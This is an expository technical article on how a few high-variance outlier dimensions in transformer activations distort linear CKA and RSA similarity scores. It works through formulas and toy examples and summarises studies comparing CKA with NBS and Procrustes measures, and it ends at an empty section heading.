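# How a Few High-Variance Dimensions Distort CKA and Representational Similarity Analysis in Transformers

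## Layer similarity scores and outlier dimensions

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of inputs. Each method compares the two layers' activations on those inputs and returns a single number. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in neuroscience in 2008. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and mostly used its simplest form, linear CKA.

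Both scores are now used in research on transformers, often for practical purposes. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA to compare a language model's layers so that redundant ones can be merged, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to measure how far noisy training data moved a model's internal values. In transformers, a few coordinates take values many times larger than the rest, so a score built from products of values weights those coordinates heavily.

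### From activations to a Gram matrix

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, often of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, write this as $H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(H_i)$, where $H_i$ holds the vectors that enter layer $i$ and $F_i$ computes the layer's update. The running sum $H$ is called the residual stream, and most comparisons of transformer layers compare it at different depths.

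To compare anything, a researcher feeds the model $n$ inputs, records one vector of length $d$ for each at a chosen layer, and stacks the vectors as rows. The result is the activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per dimension. (A row may stand for a single token or for a whole text, and the choice turns out to matter.)

Dimension 7 of one network does not correspond to dimension 7 of a separately trained network, and the two networks may not even have the same width. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) gives an example of two representations that differ in every entry but become identical when one is rotated. Within one transformer, column 7 is the same channel in every layer, because all layers add to the same residual stream. But a later layer may represent the same information in different coordinates than an earlier layer, so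 a column-by-column comparison can miss a match there too.

Kornblith and colleagues suggest that comparing representations might show whether the same architecture learns similar ones from different random starting points, which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another, and how much the training data matters. Because the representations don't share coordinates, CKA and RSA both compare the inputs with one another within each representation, then compare the two resulting tables. For $n$ inputs, each table has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the width of the layer.

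For linear CKA, the table is the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$, which holds the inner product of every pair of rows of $X$. Before computing it, linear CKA subtracts from each column of $X$ its mean over the $n$ inputs, so that every dimension averages zero. The entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is then large and positive when both lie on the same side of the average input, and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

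### Linear CKA on three inputs

Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of two centered Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, each read as one long list of $n^2$ numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

Here $\langle K, L\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|K\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the score in this form but centers the Gram matrix instead of the columns, which is equivalent. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

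Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity, $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, that turns the comparison of inputs into a comparison of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is, up to a factor of $n-1$, the covariance between one dimension of $X$ and one dimension of $Y$ across the inputs, so the numerator sums squared covariances over every pair of dimensions. Dividing it by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of independence. The covariance and Gram forms always give the same value, so one can use whichever has the smaller matrix. With 10,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the covariance form's matrix has about 17 million entries and the Gram form's has 100 million.

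Take three texts and two layers with two dimensions each.

| Text | $X$, raw | $X$, centered | $Y$, raw | $Y$, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |

The Gram matrices of the centered values are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0\\ -2 & 4 & -2\\ 0 & -2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

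Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry gives 10 from the diagonal and 4 from the rest, so the numerator is 14. The squared entries of $K$ sum to 40 and those of $L$ to 10, so CKA is $14/\sqrt{40 \times 10} = 0.70$. The covariance form takes less arithmetic. $X^\top Y$ has the entries 2, 1, 0 and 3, whose squares also sum to 14. $X^\top X$ has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{4+36} = \sqrt{40}$, the same as that of $K$.

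### RSA on the same inputs

RSA first builds a dissimilarity matrix for each representation, a table of the distance between every pair of inputs. It then correlates the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal of one matrix with the corresponding entries of the other. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kriegeskorte's group originally compared inputs by the Pearson correlation between their activation vectors, then compared the two matrices by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. The group also suggested other distances, including Euclidean distance, and RSA lets the user choose both the distance and the way to compare the matrices.

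In the toy example, the Euclidean distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are 3.16, 2 and 3.16 in $X$, and 2.24, 2.24 and 1.41 in $Y$. The original choice, correlation distance, would not work here because the correlation between vectors of length two is always 1 or −1. The Pearson and Spearman correlations of the two lists are both −0.5, whereas CKA gave 0.70 for the same data. Three pairs are far too few for the RSA or CKA score to mean much, but the scores differ because RSA leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's squared distance from the average input and contributes 10 of the 14 in CKA's numerator. RSA also subtracts the average distance before correlating.

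### Rotation, uniform scaling and the scaling of one dimension

Rotating the activations does not change linear CKA. A rotation multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, so the Gram matrix stays the same, $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The same holds for reflections and permutations of the columns. Multiplying all of $X$ by a constant also leaves the score unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator, and centering removes any constant added to a column. RSA with Euclidean distances has these same invariances, but RSA with the original correlation distance changes under rotation.

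Rescaling a single dimension is another matter. Write $x_j$ for column $j$ of the centered matrix. The Gram matrix is then a sum with one term per dimension,

$$K = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j x_j^\top,$$

and multiplying one column by 10 makes its term a hundred times larger while every other term stays as it was. In the example, stretching the first dimension of $X$ tenfold moves CKA with $Y$ from 0.70 to 0.80. Stretching the second dimension instead moves it to 0.48. And if one compares $X$ with its own copy, the copy having its first column multiplied by 10, the score is 0.34, although each table can be recovered exactly from the other.

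That last number is a reason to be careful with the common reading of a low CKA as a sign of fundamental change. A low CKA does mean that distances between inputs have changed, but the score alone can't show whether the change is fundamental or comes from the scale of one coordinate out of thousands. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* correctly points out that a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1, but then takes a low CKA as "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the samples relate to one another.

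Kornblith and colleagues wanted similarity scores to be sensitive to the scale of individual dimensions. Any invertible linear map is a rotation, then a separate scaling of each axis, then another rotation, so a score unaffected by rotations and single-axis scalings would be unaffected by every invertible linear map. They prove that such a score cannot distinguish two full-rank representations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. For example, it would give the same value for practically every pair of 4,096-dimensional layers compared on 1,000 texts.

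"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also argues that scale seems to carry information, because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Its tests support this, at least for images. On ten small convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, linear CKA correctly matched corresponding layers 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and the best score based on canonical correlation analysis, an older method that discards most or all information about scale, managed 15.1%. On transformers of the time, every score passed the test, and a canonical correlation score did slightly better than linear CKA.

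Comparing layers with similarity scores such as CKA assumes that high-variance directions are the ones worth comparing, but in a transformer one of those directions may be a single outlier dimension.

### Outlier dimensions

The transformer architecture gives no reason for any coordinate of the residual stream to stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a study from Anthropic, explains that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices. One could therefore rotate the stream, apply the opposite rotation to those matrices, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. A large feature should be spread over all the axes, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each. However, Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other.

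Elhage and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 wide. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the dimensions in which any activation had an absolute value above 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60, or roughly 2 to 5 percent of the width, and the number grew with depth. This criterion is loose, since one large value among about 131,000 tokens is enough for a dimension to count. They also measured kurtosis, which requires no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Across the coordinates of each activation vector, kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

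Rotating the representations does not remove the outliers' effect on CKA, because the Gram matrix is unchanged. The high-variance direction is still there, but it no longer lines up with an axis. Alignment with an axis matters for the remedies, because several of them work on one column at a time.

The origin of the outliers is only partly settled. Elhage and colleagues still found them after removing the axis-dependent part of layer normalization (the step that rescales each vector before a layer uses it), and they found little sign that floating-point rounding was responsible. They suspected Adam, the standard optimizer, which scales each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's squared gradient, but they did not claim to have proved it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that, for products of weight matrices, Adam's path depends on the choice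 of axes, because squaring a gradient entry by entry gives a different result if the gradient is rotated first. Plain gradient descent and the newer optimizer Muon follow the same path in any rotated frame. The paper does not measure outlier dimensions. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) does, and it links them to both normalization layers and Adam's large per-coordinate step sizes. Removing standard normalization sharply reduced the outliers, and so did using an optimizer that does not work coordinate by coordinate. Qiu and colleagues think the outliers serve to increase the divisor in normalization, which shrinks everything else. When they capped activations at 100 while training an otherwise standard model with 2 billion parameters, training diverged.

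Newer and larger models also have outlier dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight language models with widths from 3,584 to 5,120, using 50,000 passages of Wikipedia text. They counted a dimension as an outlier when its median value across the passages fell among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer, and found between 4 (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B). This rule can flag at most 2% of a layer's dimensions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Some models use these dimensions to make predictions. Setting the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B to zero cut the accuracy of its next-word predictions from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers barely changed accuracy.

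Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 all have fixed dimensions with unusually large values on most tokens. One of these in Qwen3-235B is dimension 1423, which also exceeds 1,000 on the first token of a text. Extreme values like this that occur on only a few tokens are called massive activations. The two phenomena don't always occur together, since GPT-OSS has the persistent dimensions but no massive activations.

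Some outlier dimensions may recur across layers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that dimension 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B stands out in the attention output weights of all 32 layers. Activations need not show the same pattern. Macocco and colleagues measured activations and found that most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers.

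Nearly all of these counts of outlier dimensions are based on the magnitude of activations, but linear CKA depends on their variance. If a coordinate equals 1,000 for every text, centering removes its contribution to the Gram matrix. A coordinate that varies between 900 and 1,100 still contributes after centering, and its standard deviation may be near 100. Having many outlier dimensions therefore does not by itself mean that CKA is distorted.

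He et al. compute the root-mean-square activation of each dimension and take the kurtosis of those $d$ numbers, which is 1 when all dimensions are equally large and $d$ when only one is nonzero. If the activations are centered, $d$ divided by this kurtosis is the effective dimension, defined as the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. For example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a kurtosis of 100 has an effective dimension of 10.

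In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components it takes to explain a given share of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapses in the middle layers, where very few components explain even 90 or 95 percent of the variance, and recovers only in the last layers. Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2 compress gradually, without this collapse. The collapse coincides with very large activations: the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach values near 8,000, while Llama-3-8B stays around 30 to 40. Li and Subramani did not remove the outlier dimensions to test whether they cause the collapse, so the evidence for a link is strong but only correlational. It suggests that CKA between middle layers is much more likely to be distorted in Qwen2.5 models than in Llama models.

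## How one high-variance dimension can raise or lower linear CKA

A coordinate can dominate a linear CKA score while holding only a small part of a layer's variance, because linear CKA squares the variances. In a layer with 768 dimensions, as in the language model BERT-base, a coordinate with 11.5% of the total variance can supply 93% of the weight. Whether this raises or lowers the score depends on the other layer in the comparison.

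### The squared-variance share

Linear CKA divides the overlap of two Gram matrices by the size of each, and the size is the easier place to see how much one dimension counts. Since the centered Gram matrix is the sum of $x_j x_j^\top$ over the dimensions, its squared norm takes in every pair of terms:

$$\|K\|_F^2 = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} \langle x_j x_j^\top,\, x_k x_k^\top\rangle_F = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} (x_j^\top x_k)^2$$

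Here $x_j^\top x_k$ is $n-1$ times the covariance $c_{jk}$ of dimensions $j$ and $k$, and the factor $n-1$ cancels in the score. (*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) writes out the cancellation with $n$ in place of $n-1$, which makes no difference to the score.)

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, every $c_{jk}$ with $j \neq k$ is zero, and only the variances $v_j = c_{jj}$ remain. The squared norm is then proportional to $\sum_j v_j^2$, and the part of it that comes from dimension $j$ is the squared-variance share:

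$$w_j = \frac{v_j^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}$$

Suppose 767 of the 768 dimensions have variance 1, and let the variance of the last one grow.

| Variance of the outlier | Standard deviation | Share of total variance | Squared-variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| 27.7 | 5.3 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 11.5% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 57% | 99.9% |

The outlier reaches half the weight when its variance equals the square root of the number of other dimensions, which is 27.7 for 767 of them. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the required variance is 64, only 1.5% of the total. The wider the layer, the smaller the fraction of total variance an outlier needs to reach half the weight.

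The effective dimension of such a layer makes CKA seem to depend on many more directions than it does. With the outlier at variance 100, the effective dimension is $867^2/10{,}767$, or about 70. Applying the same formula to the squared variances, which are the weights CKA uses, gives 1.16.

Real activations are correlated, which somewhat reduces the outlier's share of the squared norm, because the squared covariances between ordinary dimensions also add to that norm. If every pair of the 767 ordinary dimensions had a correlation of 0.1, their squared covariances would add about 5,900 to a squared norm of 10,767, and the share of the variance-100 outlier would fall from 93% to 60%. The outlier would need a variance of about 82 instead of 27.7 to account for half of the squared norm. The numbers for uncorrelated dimensions are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

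A direction that has a fraction $p$ of the total variance and is uncorrelated with everything else has a squared-variance share of at least $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, however the rest of the variance is distributed. This minimum is 50% when the direction has half the variance and 98.8% when it has 90%. Li and Subramani found that very few principal components explain 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, so a CKA score for those layers compares little besides those few components.

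### Three comparisons with an outlier of variance 100

The weight alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. Take layers with 768 dimensions and an outlier of variance 100, as before, and assume enough samples that unrelated dimensions have covariances close to zero. (With few samples they don't, and CKA comes out too high for reasons that have nothing to do with outliers.)

Let two layers share the outlier and nothing else. The outlier coordinate has the same values in both, while the remaining 767 dimensions of one layer are independent of the remaining 767 of the other. The only nonzero entry of the cross-covariance matrix is 100, so the numerator of CKA is $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Each layer has a squared norm of $10{,}000 + 767$, and the score is

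$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}767} \approx 0.93.$$

Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.93, but it would be zero without the outlier dimension. The layers agree on only one number per input, the value of that dimension, yet a reader who sees 0.93 would normally conclude that they represent the inputs in nearly the same way.

Now let the two layers be identical, except that in one of them a single dimension is ten times larger. Before the enlargement every dimension has variance 1. The covariance between the original dimension and its enlarged copy is 10, and the other 767 dimensions contribute covariances of 1, so the numerator is $100 + 767 = 867$. The squared norms are 768 and 10,767:

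$$\frac{867}{\sqrt{768}\,\sqrt{10{,}767}} \approx 0.30$$

CKA falls slowly at first and then quickly as the dimension grows. It is 0.99 when the dimension is twice its original size, 0.77 at five times, and 0.07 at thirty times.

The last comparison reverses the shared-outlier one. The two layers have 767 identical dimensions of variance 1, and each also has an outlier of its own, unrelated to anything in the other layer. The outliers now contribute nothing to the numerator and nearly everything to the denominator:

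$$\frac{767}{10{,}767} \approx 0.07$$

Without the two outliers, CKA would be exactly 1. The score is almost as low as in that example when the outliers are not noise. If both layers have the same 768 dimensions, but one enlarges dimension 5 tenfold and the other enlarges dimension 9 by the same factor, the numerator is $100 + 100 + 766$ and CKA is 0.09.

### When the score rises and when it falls

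A single formula covers all of these comparisons. Suppose the outlier dimension of each layer is uncorrelated with the other dimensions, both in its own layer and in the other one. Write $w_X$ and $w_Y$ for the squared-variance shares of the two outliers, $\rho$ for the correlation between them across the inputs, and $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$ for the score one would get after deleting both. Splitting the numerator and the two norms into an outlier part and a remainder gives

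$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \sqrt{w_X w_Y}\;\rho^2 \;+\; \sqrt{(1-w_X)(1-w_Y)}\;\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The 767 ordinary dimensions may be correlated among themselves in any way, as long as the shares are computed from the full norm.

When the outlier has the same share in both layers, the two weights add up to 1, and CKA is a weighted average of $\rho^2$ and $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$. The outlier then raises the score if $\rho^2$ is greater than $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$ and lowers it if $\rho^2$ is smaller. For example, if both shares are 93% and the outliers correlate at 0.9, then $\rho^2$ is 0.81. If the other 767 dimensions match almost perfectly, with a CKA of 0.95, the overall score is 0.82. If they barely match, with a CKA of 0.2, it is 0.77. A difference of 0.75 in the CKA of the other dimensions therefore changes the overall score by only about 0.05.

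When the shares differ, the weights add up to less than 1, and CKA can't exceed their sum. With a share of 93% in one layer and 50% in the other, CKA can't exceed 0.87 even if both layers hold the same information. For the tenfold enlargement, the maximum is 0.30, and the score reaches it. An outlier that is large in only one of the two layers therefore lowers the score, however well its values match.

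Outliers probably inflate CKA between neighboring transformer layers more often than they deflate it. These layers add to the same residual stream, so a coordinate with a large variance at one depth tends to keep both its values and its variance at the next. Deflation is more likely when an outlier appears or grows sharply between the two depths. This may happen when comparing the last layer with an earlier one, since Macocco and colleagues found that many last-layer outliers were unremarkable in earlier layers. If a handful of tokens produce the outlier's variance, the formula still applies, but $\rho$ depends almost entirely on those tokens.

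Linear CKA is less erratic when a layer has many outlier dimensions. In a layer 1,280 wide, twenty uncorrelated dimensions of variance 100 jointly hold 99.4% of the weight, but each has only about 5%, so a mismatch in one of them lowers the score only slightly. The other 1,260 dimensions still have almost no effect on the score.

### Principal components instead of coordinates

The assumption of uncorrelated dimensions is easy to drop, because every centered activation matrix has a set of directions that are uncorrelated by construction, its principal components. Kornblith and colleagues use them to rewrite linear CKA as a sum over pairs, one component from each layer:

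$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i^X\, \lambda_j^Y\, \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

The vector $u_i^X$ lists the position of each of the $n$ inputs along component $i$ of $X$, scaled to length 1, so $\langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2$ is the squared correlation between component $i$ of $X$ and component $j$ of $Y$. Because $\lambda_i^X$ is $n-1$ times the variance along component $i$, linear CKA weights each squared correlation in proportion to the product of the two components' variances. The squared-variance share is exact for principal components, even when the coordinates are correlated.

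Mean squared canonical correlation, a common form of canonical correlation analysis, sums the same squared correlations as CKA but doesn't weight them by variance, and divides by the number of components. A direction with a millionth of the variance therefore counts as much as the largest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that, as a result, the method rates two representations as similar when some invertible linear map carries one onto the other. No dimension's size can affect this score, whether or not it is an outlier. Kornblith and colleagues noted that other weightings are possible and that some may suit certain settings better than CKA's, but they left the question open.

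Linear CKA does not change when the activations are rotated. Suppose the layer with one outlier of variance 100 is rotated so that the outlier direction spreads evenly over all 768 axes. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1.13, and a search for outlier dimensions finds nothing. The covariance between any two coordinates has a magnitude of only 0.13, but the squares of the 589,056 off-diagonal entries add up to about 9,800 of the covariance matrix's squared Frobenius norm of 10,767. All the scores worked out above stay the same. *Geometric Stability* (2026) contrasts CKA with a score built on random partitions of the coordinates, which does change under rotation. When checking whether a CKA score is at risk, it is safer to compute the squared-variance share of the top principal component than the shares of single columns, which can miss the problem.

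High-variance directions can still be important. In the next-to-last layer of Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, networks with different starting weights shared about 10 dimensions, which matches the number of classes in the dataset. Weighting by variance picked out what those networks had learned. In transformers, though, a direction can have high variance for reasons unrelated to the comparison a researcher wants to make, and the researcher can't tell from the CKA score alone which case applies.

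Computing CKA more than once helps. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, had fitted several linear transformations to the image representations of CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer, to bring them closer to human judgments of similarity. They computed CKA on the full representations, again with only the 10 largest principal components, and a third time with those 10 removed. Among the top 10 components, the transformations designed to preserve fine detail resembled an unconstrained one that had fitted the human judgments and wrecked the local structure. Among the remaining components, they resembled the original representation more closely. A single score over all components would have blended these results in proportion to squared variance. (The cutoff of 10 is a choice, and a layer with one dominant outlier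 would call for a cutoff of 1.)

### Replacing one component with noise

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked what drives high similarity scores between models and recordings of brain activity. Part of their answer is a formula for how much each principal component affects the score. They replaced the values of a dataset $X$ along one principal component $k$ with random noise of the same variance, then compared the altered dataset $\tilde X_k$ with the original.

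The effect follows from the sum over pairs. The untouched components match themselves perfectly and don't correlate with one another, so each contributes $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator. With many samples the noise correlates with hardly anything, so component $k$ contributes almost nothing. The denominator doesn't change, because the noise has the same variance as the values it replaced. That leaves

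$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, \tilde X_k) \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = 1 - w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the squared-variance share of the component. This is the comparison with private outliers again, now for a component of any size.

Cloos and colleagues derived a matching formula for Normalized Bures Similarity (NBS), which differs from CKA mainly in the matrix norm:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k) \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

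Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, whereas the Frobenius norm in CKA is the square root of the sum of their squares. For $XX^\top$ the nuclear norm is the total variance times $n-1$. Each component therefore counts in proportion to its variance in NBS and to its squared variance in CKA.

They checked both formulas on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, covering the prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye field, the motor cortex and two stages of the visual system. The sets ranged from 141 to 1,220 neurons. In each set they replaced one component at a time and computed the scores. CKA fell with the square of the component's variance and NBS fell in proportion to the variance, close to the predicted curves in all five sets. Although these tests used brain recordings, the derivation relies only on the variances and a large sample, so it should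 also apply to transformer activations.

The third measure in their comparison is the angular Procrustes distance. Procrustes methods rotate one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure what mismatch is left. The angle that remains is the arccosine of NBS, which Cloos and colleagues rescaled into a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{angular Procrustes score} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$$

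The angular Procrustes score is more sensitive to small components than NBS because it uses the arccosine of NBS. Near 1 the arccosine curve is almost vertical, so a tiny drop in NBS produces a much larger change in angle. In the 768-dimensional layer with the outlier of variance 100, replacing one ordinary dimension with noise lowers CKA by 0.0001, NBS by 0.001, and the angular Procrustes score by 0.03. When the replaced component is large, NBS is far from 1, the arccosine is nearly straight, and NBS and the angular score fall roughly in parallel.

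The measures differ just as much on the comparisons with outliers of variance 100, again assuming unlimited samples.

| Comparison | Linear CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier, everything else unrelated | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Identical, but one dimension enlarged tenfold in one layer | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Identical, plus a private outlier in each layer | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

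In every row of the table, NBS and Procrustes match a person's judgment of the two layers much more closely than CKA does, but they need more data. NBS sums singular values without squaring them, so it doesn't suppress the many small covariances that arise by chance. With 10,000 samples, these chance covariances would raise the 0.12 in the table to roughly 0.3, while CKA would hardly change.

Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a neural recording, tracking when each principal component of the recording became recoverable from the adjusted data. Under every measure, the largest component became recoverable first. Smaller components became recoverable at much lower scores under angular Procrustes than under CKA, where some appeared only as the score neared its maximum. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced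 the recording with random data that had the same variances, so the spread of variances determined it almost entirely. For the frontal eye field, a decoder identified which feature of the stimulus the monkey was attending to less accurately from data optimized to a CKA near 1 than from the real recording.

They found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA on the frontal eye field recordings, though not the reverse. They tested this on one dataset, as they note, and CKA's dependence on squared variance suggests that the relation weakens in wide layers. For example, if two layers share 4,095 dimensions of variance 1 and each also has a private outlier dimension of variance 51, the outlier holds 1.2% of each layer's variance. The angular Procrustes score is 0.90, but CKA is 0.61.

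### Deleting components from BERT

Researchers had observed this insensitivity in language models well before the formula appeared. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, studied BERT-base, a transformer with 12 layers of 768 dimensions. They deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original using CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (a canonical correlation score that gives more weight to directions that matter more in the original data). To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. To gauge how much usable information was left, they also trained a simple classifier on the reduced layer to label the sentiment of sentences.

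For the last layer, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the difference between seeds | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% with all components) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

About 23 of the 768 components were left when CKA first showed a difference. By then, the layer had lost more than half of its advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

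It follows from the sum over pairs of components that the CKA between a layer and a copy keeping only some of its components is the square root of those components' share of the summed squared variances. In the example with an outlier of variance 100, deleting the 767 other dimensions would still leave a CKA of $\sqrt{0.93} \approx 0.96$ with the full layer, while NBS would be 0.34. Ding and colleagues explained their result in similar terms. When two representations differ only in their singular values, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those values, while CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate CKA. They deleted principal components and did not isolate single coordinates, so the 97% can't be attributed to outlier dimensions in particular.

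To avoid relying on a single threshold, they built benchmarks that rank a measure by how well its distances track differences in what the representations can do. One benchmark compared 140 versions of a layer, made from 10 BERT models by deleting between 0 and 767 components. They repeated it for each of the last five layers. The rank correlation between distance and lost classifier accuracy was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. CKA did best on another benchmark, which varied depth and random seed without deleting components. It scored 0.88 and 0.91 on two classification tasks, against 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.76 and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. CKA again came last, at 0.46, on a set of models fine-tuned from different seeds, which differ widely in how they handle unusual sentences.

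CKA was good at telling early layers from late ones and poor at detecting lost information, both because it gives the most weight to large components. These components change with depth and stay fairly stable between seeds, so CKA separates depths cleanly. Averaged over all the language benchmarks, the three measures scored similarly (0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA), and none of them predicted accuracy well on two especially hard test sets.

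### Added noise and duplicated features

CKA can also fall to nearly zero when a network loses no information. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train small recurrent networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity between the two. They reasoned that if the penalty were CKA, a network could easily lower it by keeping a copy of the reference solution and filling its spare dimensions with irrelevant activity.

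Their derivation takes a reference representation $X$ that occupies $k$ dimensions and a second representation $Y$ made of the same $k$ dimensions plus many dimensions of strong random noise. With noise in many more dimensions than there are samples, they show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) \lesssim \sqrt{k/P},$$

where $P$ is the number of samples. For 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 samples that is at most about 0.1, although $Y$ contains all of $X$. A linear regression that predicts $X$ from $Y$ still fits perfectly, which is why they made that regression the penalty. Predicting in the opposite direction, from $X$ to $Y$, scores only about $k/P$, because nothing in $X$ can predict the noise.

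Independent noise can lower linear CKA substantially if it is spread over many dimensions or concentrated in one. Suppose 10 dimensions of a 128-unit network hold the shared solution and the other 118 hold independent noise, all with variance 1. With unlimited samples, the CKA between this network and one that contains only the shared solution is $\sqrt{10/128} \approx 0.28$. If a single dimension holds all the noise, with variance 118, CKA drops to 0.03. For a fixed total noise variance, CKA is lowest when all the noise is in one dimension.

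Copying a feature adds nothing new to a representation, but it can distort CKA as much as adding noise does. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), a mathematical study of when two networks that solve the same task must resemble each other, restates a 2026 result by Theiss and colleagues that duplicating or rescaling a feature changes only the weight on that feature's term in the Gram matrix. The new weight is the sum of the squared scales of all the copies. A hundred identical copies of a feature with variance 1 therefore have exactly the same effect on CKA as one feature with variance 100.

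A network can make such copies without changing its output, as long as the next layer splits the original connection weight among them. Suppose two networks have the same 768 features, and one copies its fifth feature a hundred times in this way while the other copies its ninth. Their CKA is 0.09, the same as when each network enlarged a single column tenfold. With $m$ copies, CKA shrinks roughly as $2/m$ once $m$ is large. No coordinate in either network has an unusual variance, so a count of outlier dimensions would be zero, even though the largest principal component of each holds 93% of the weight.

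## When a few tokens produce the outlier dimension

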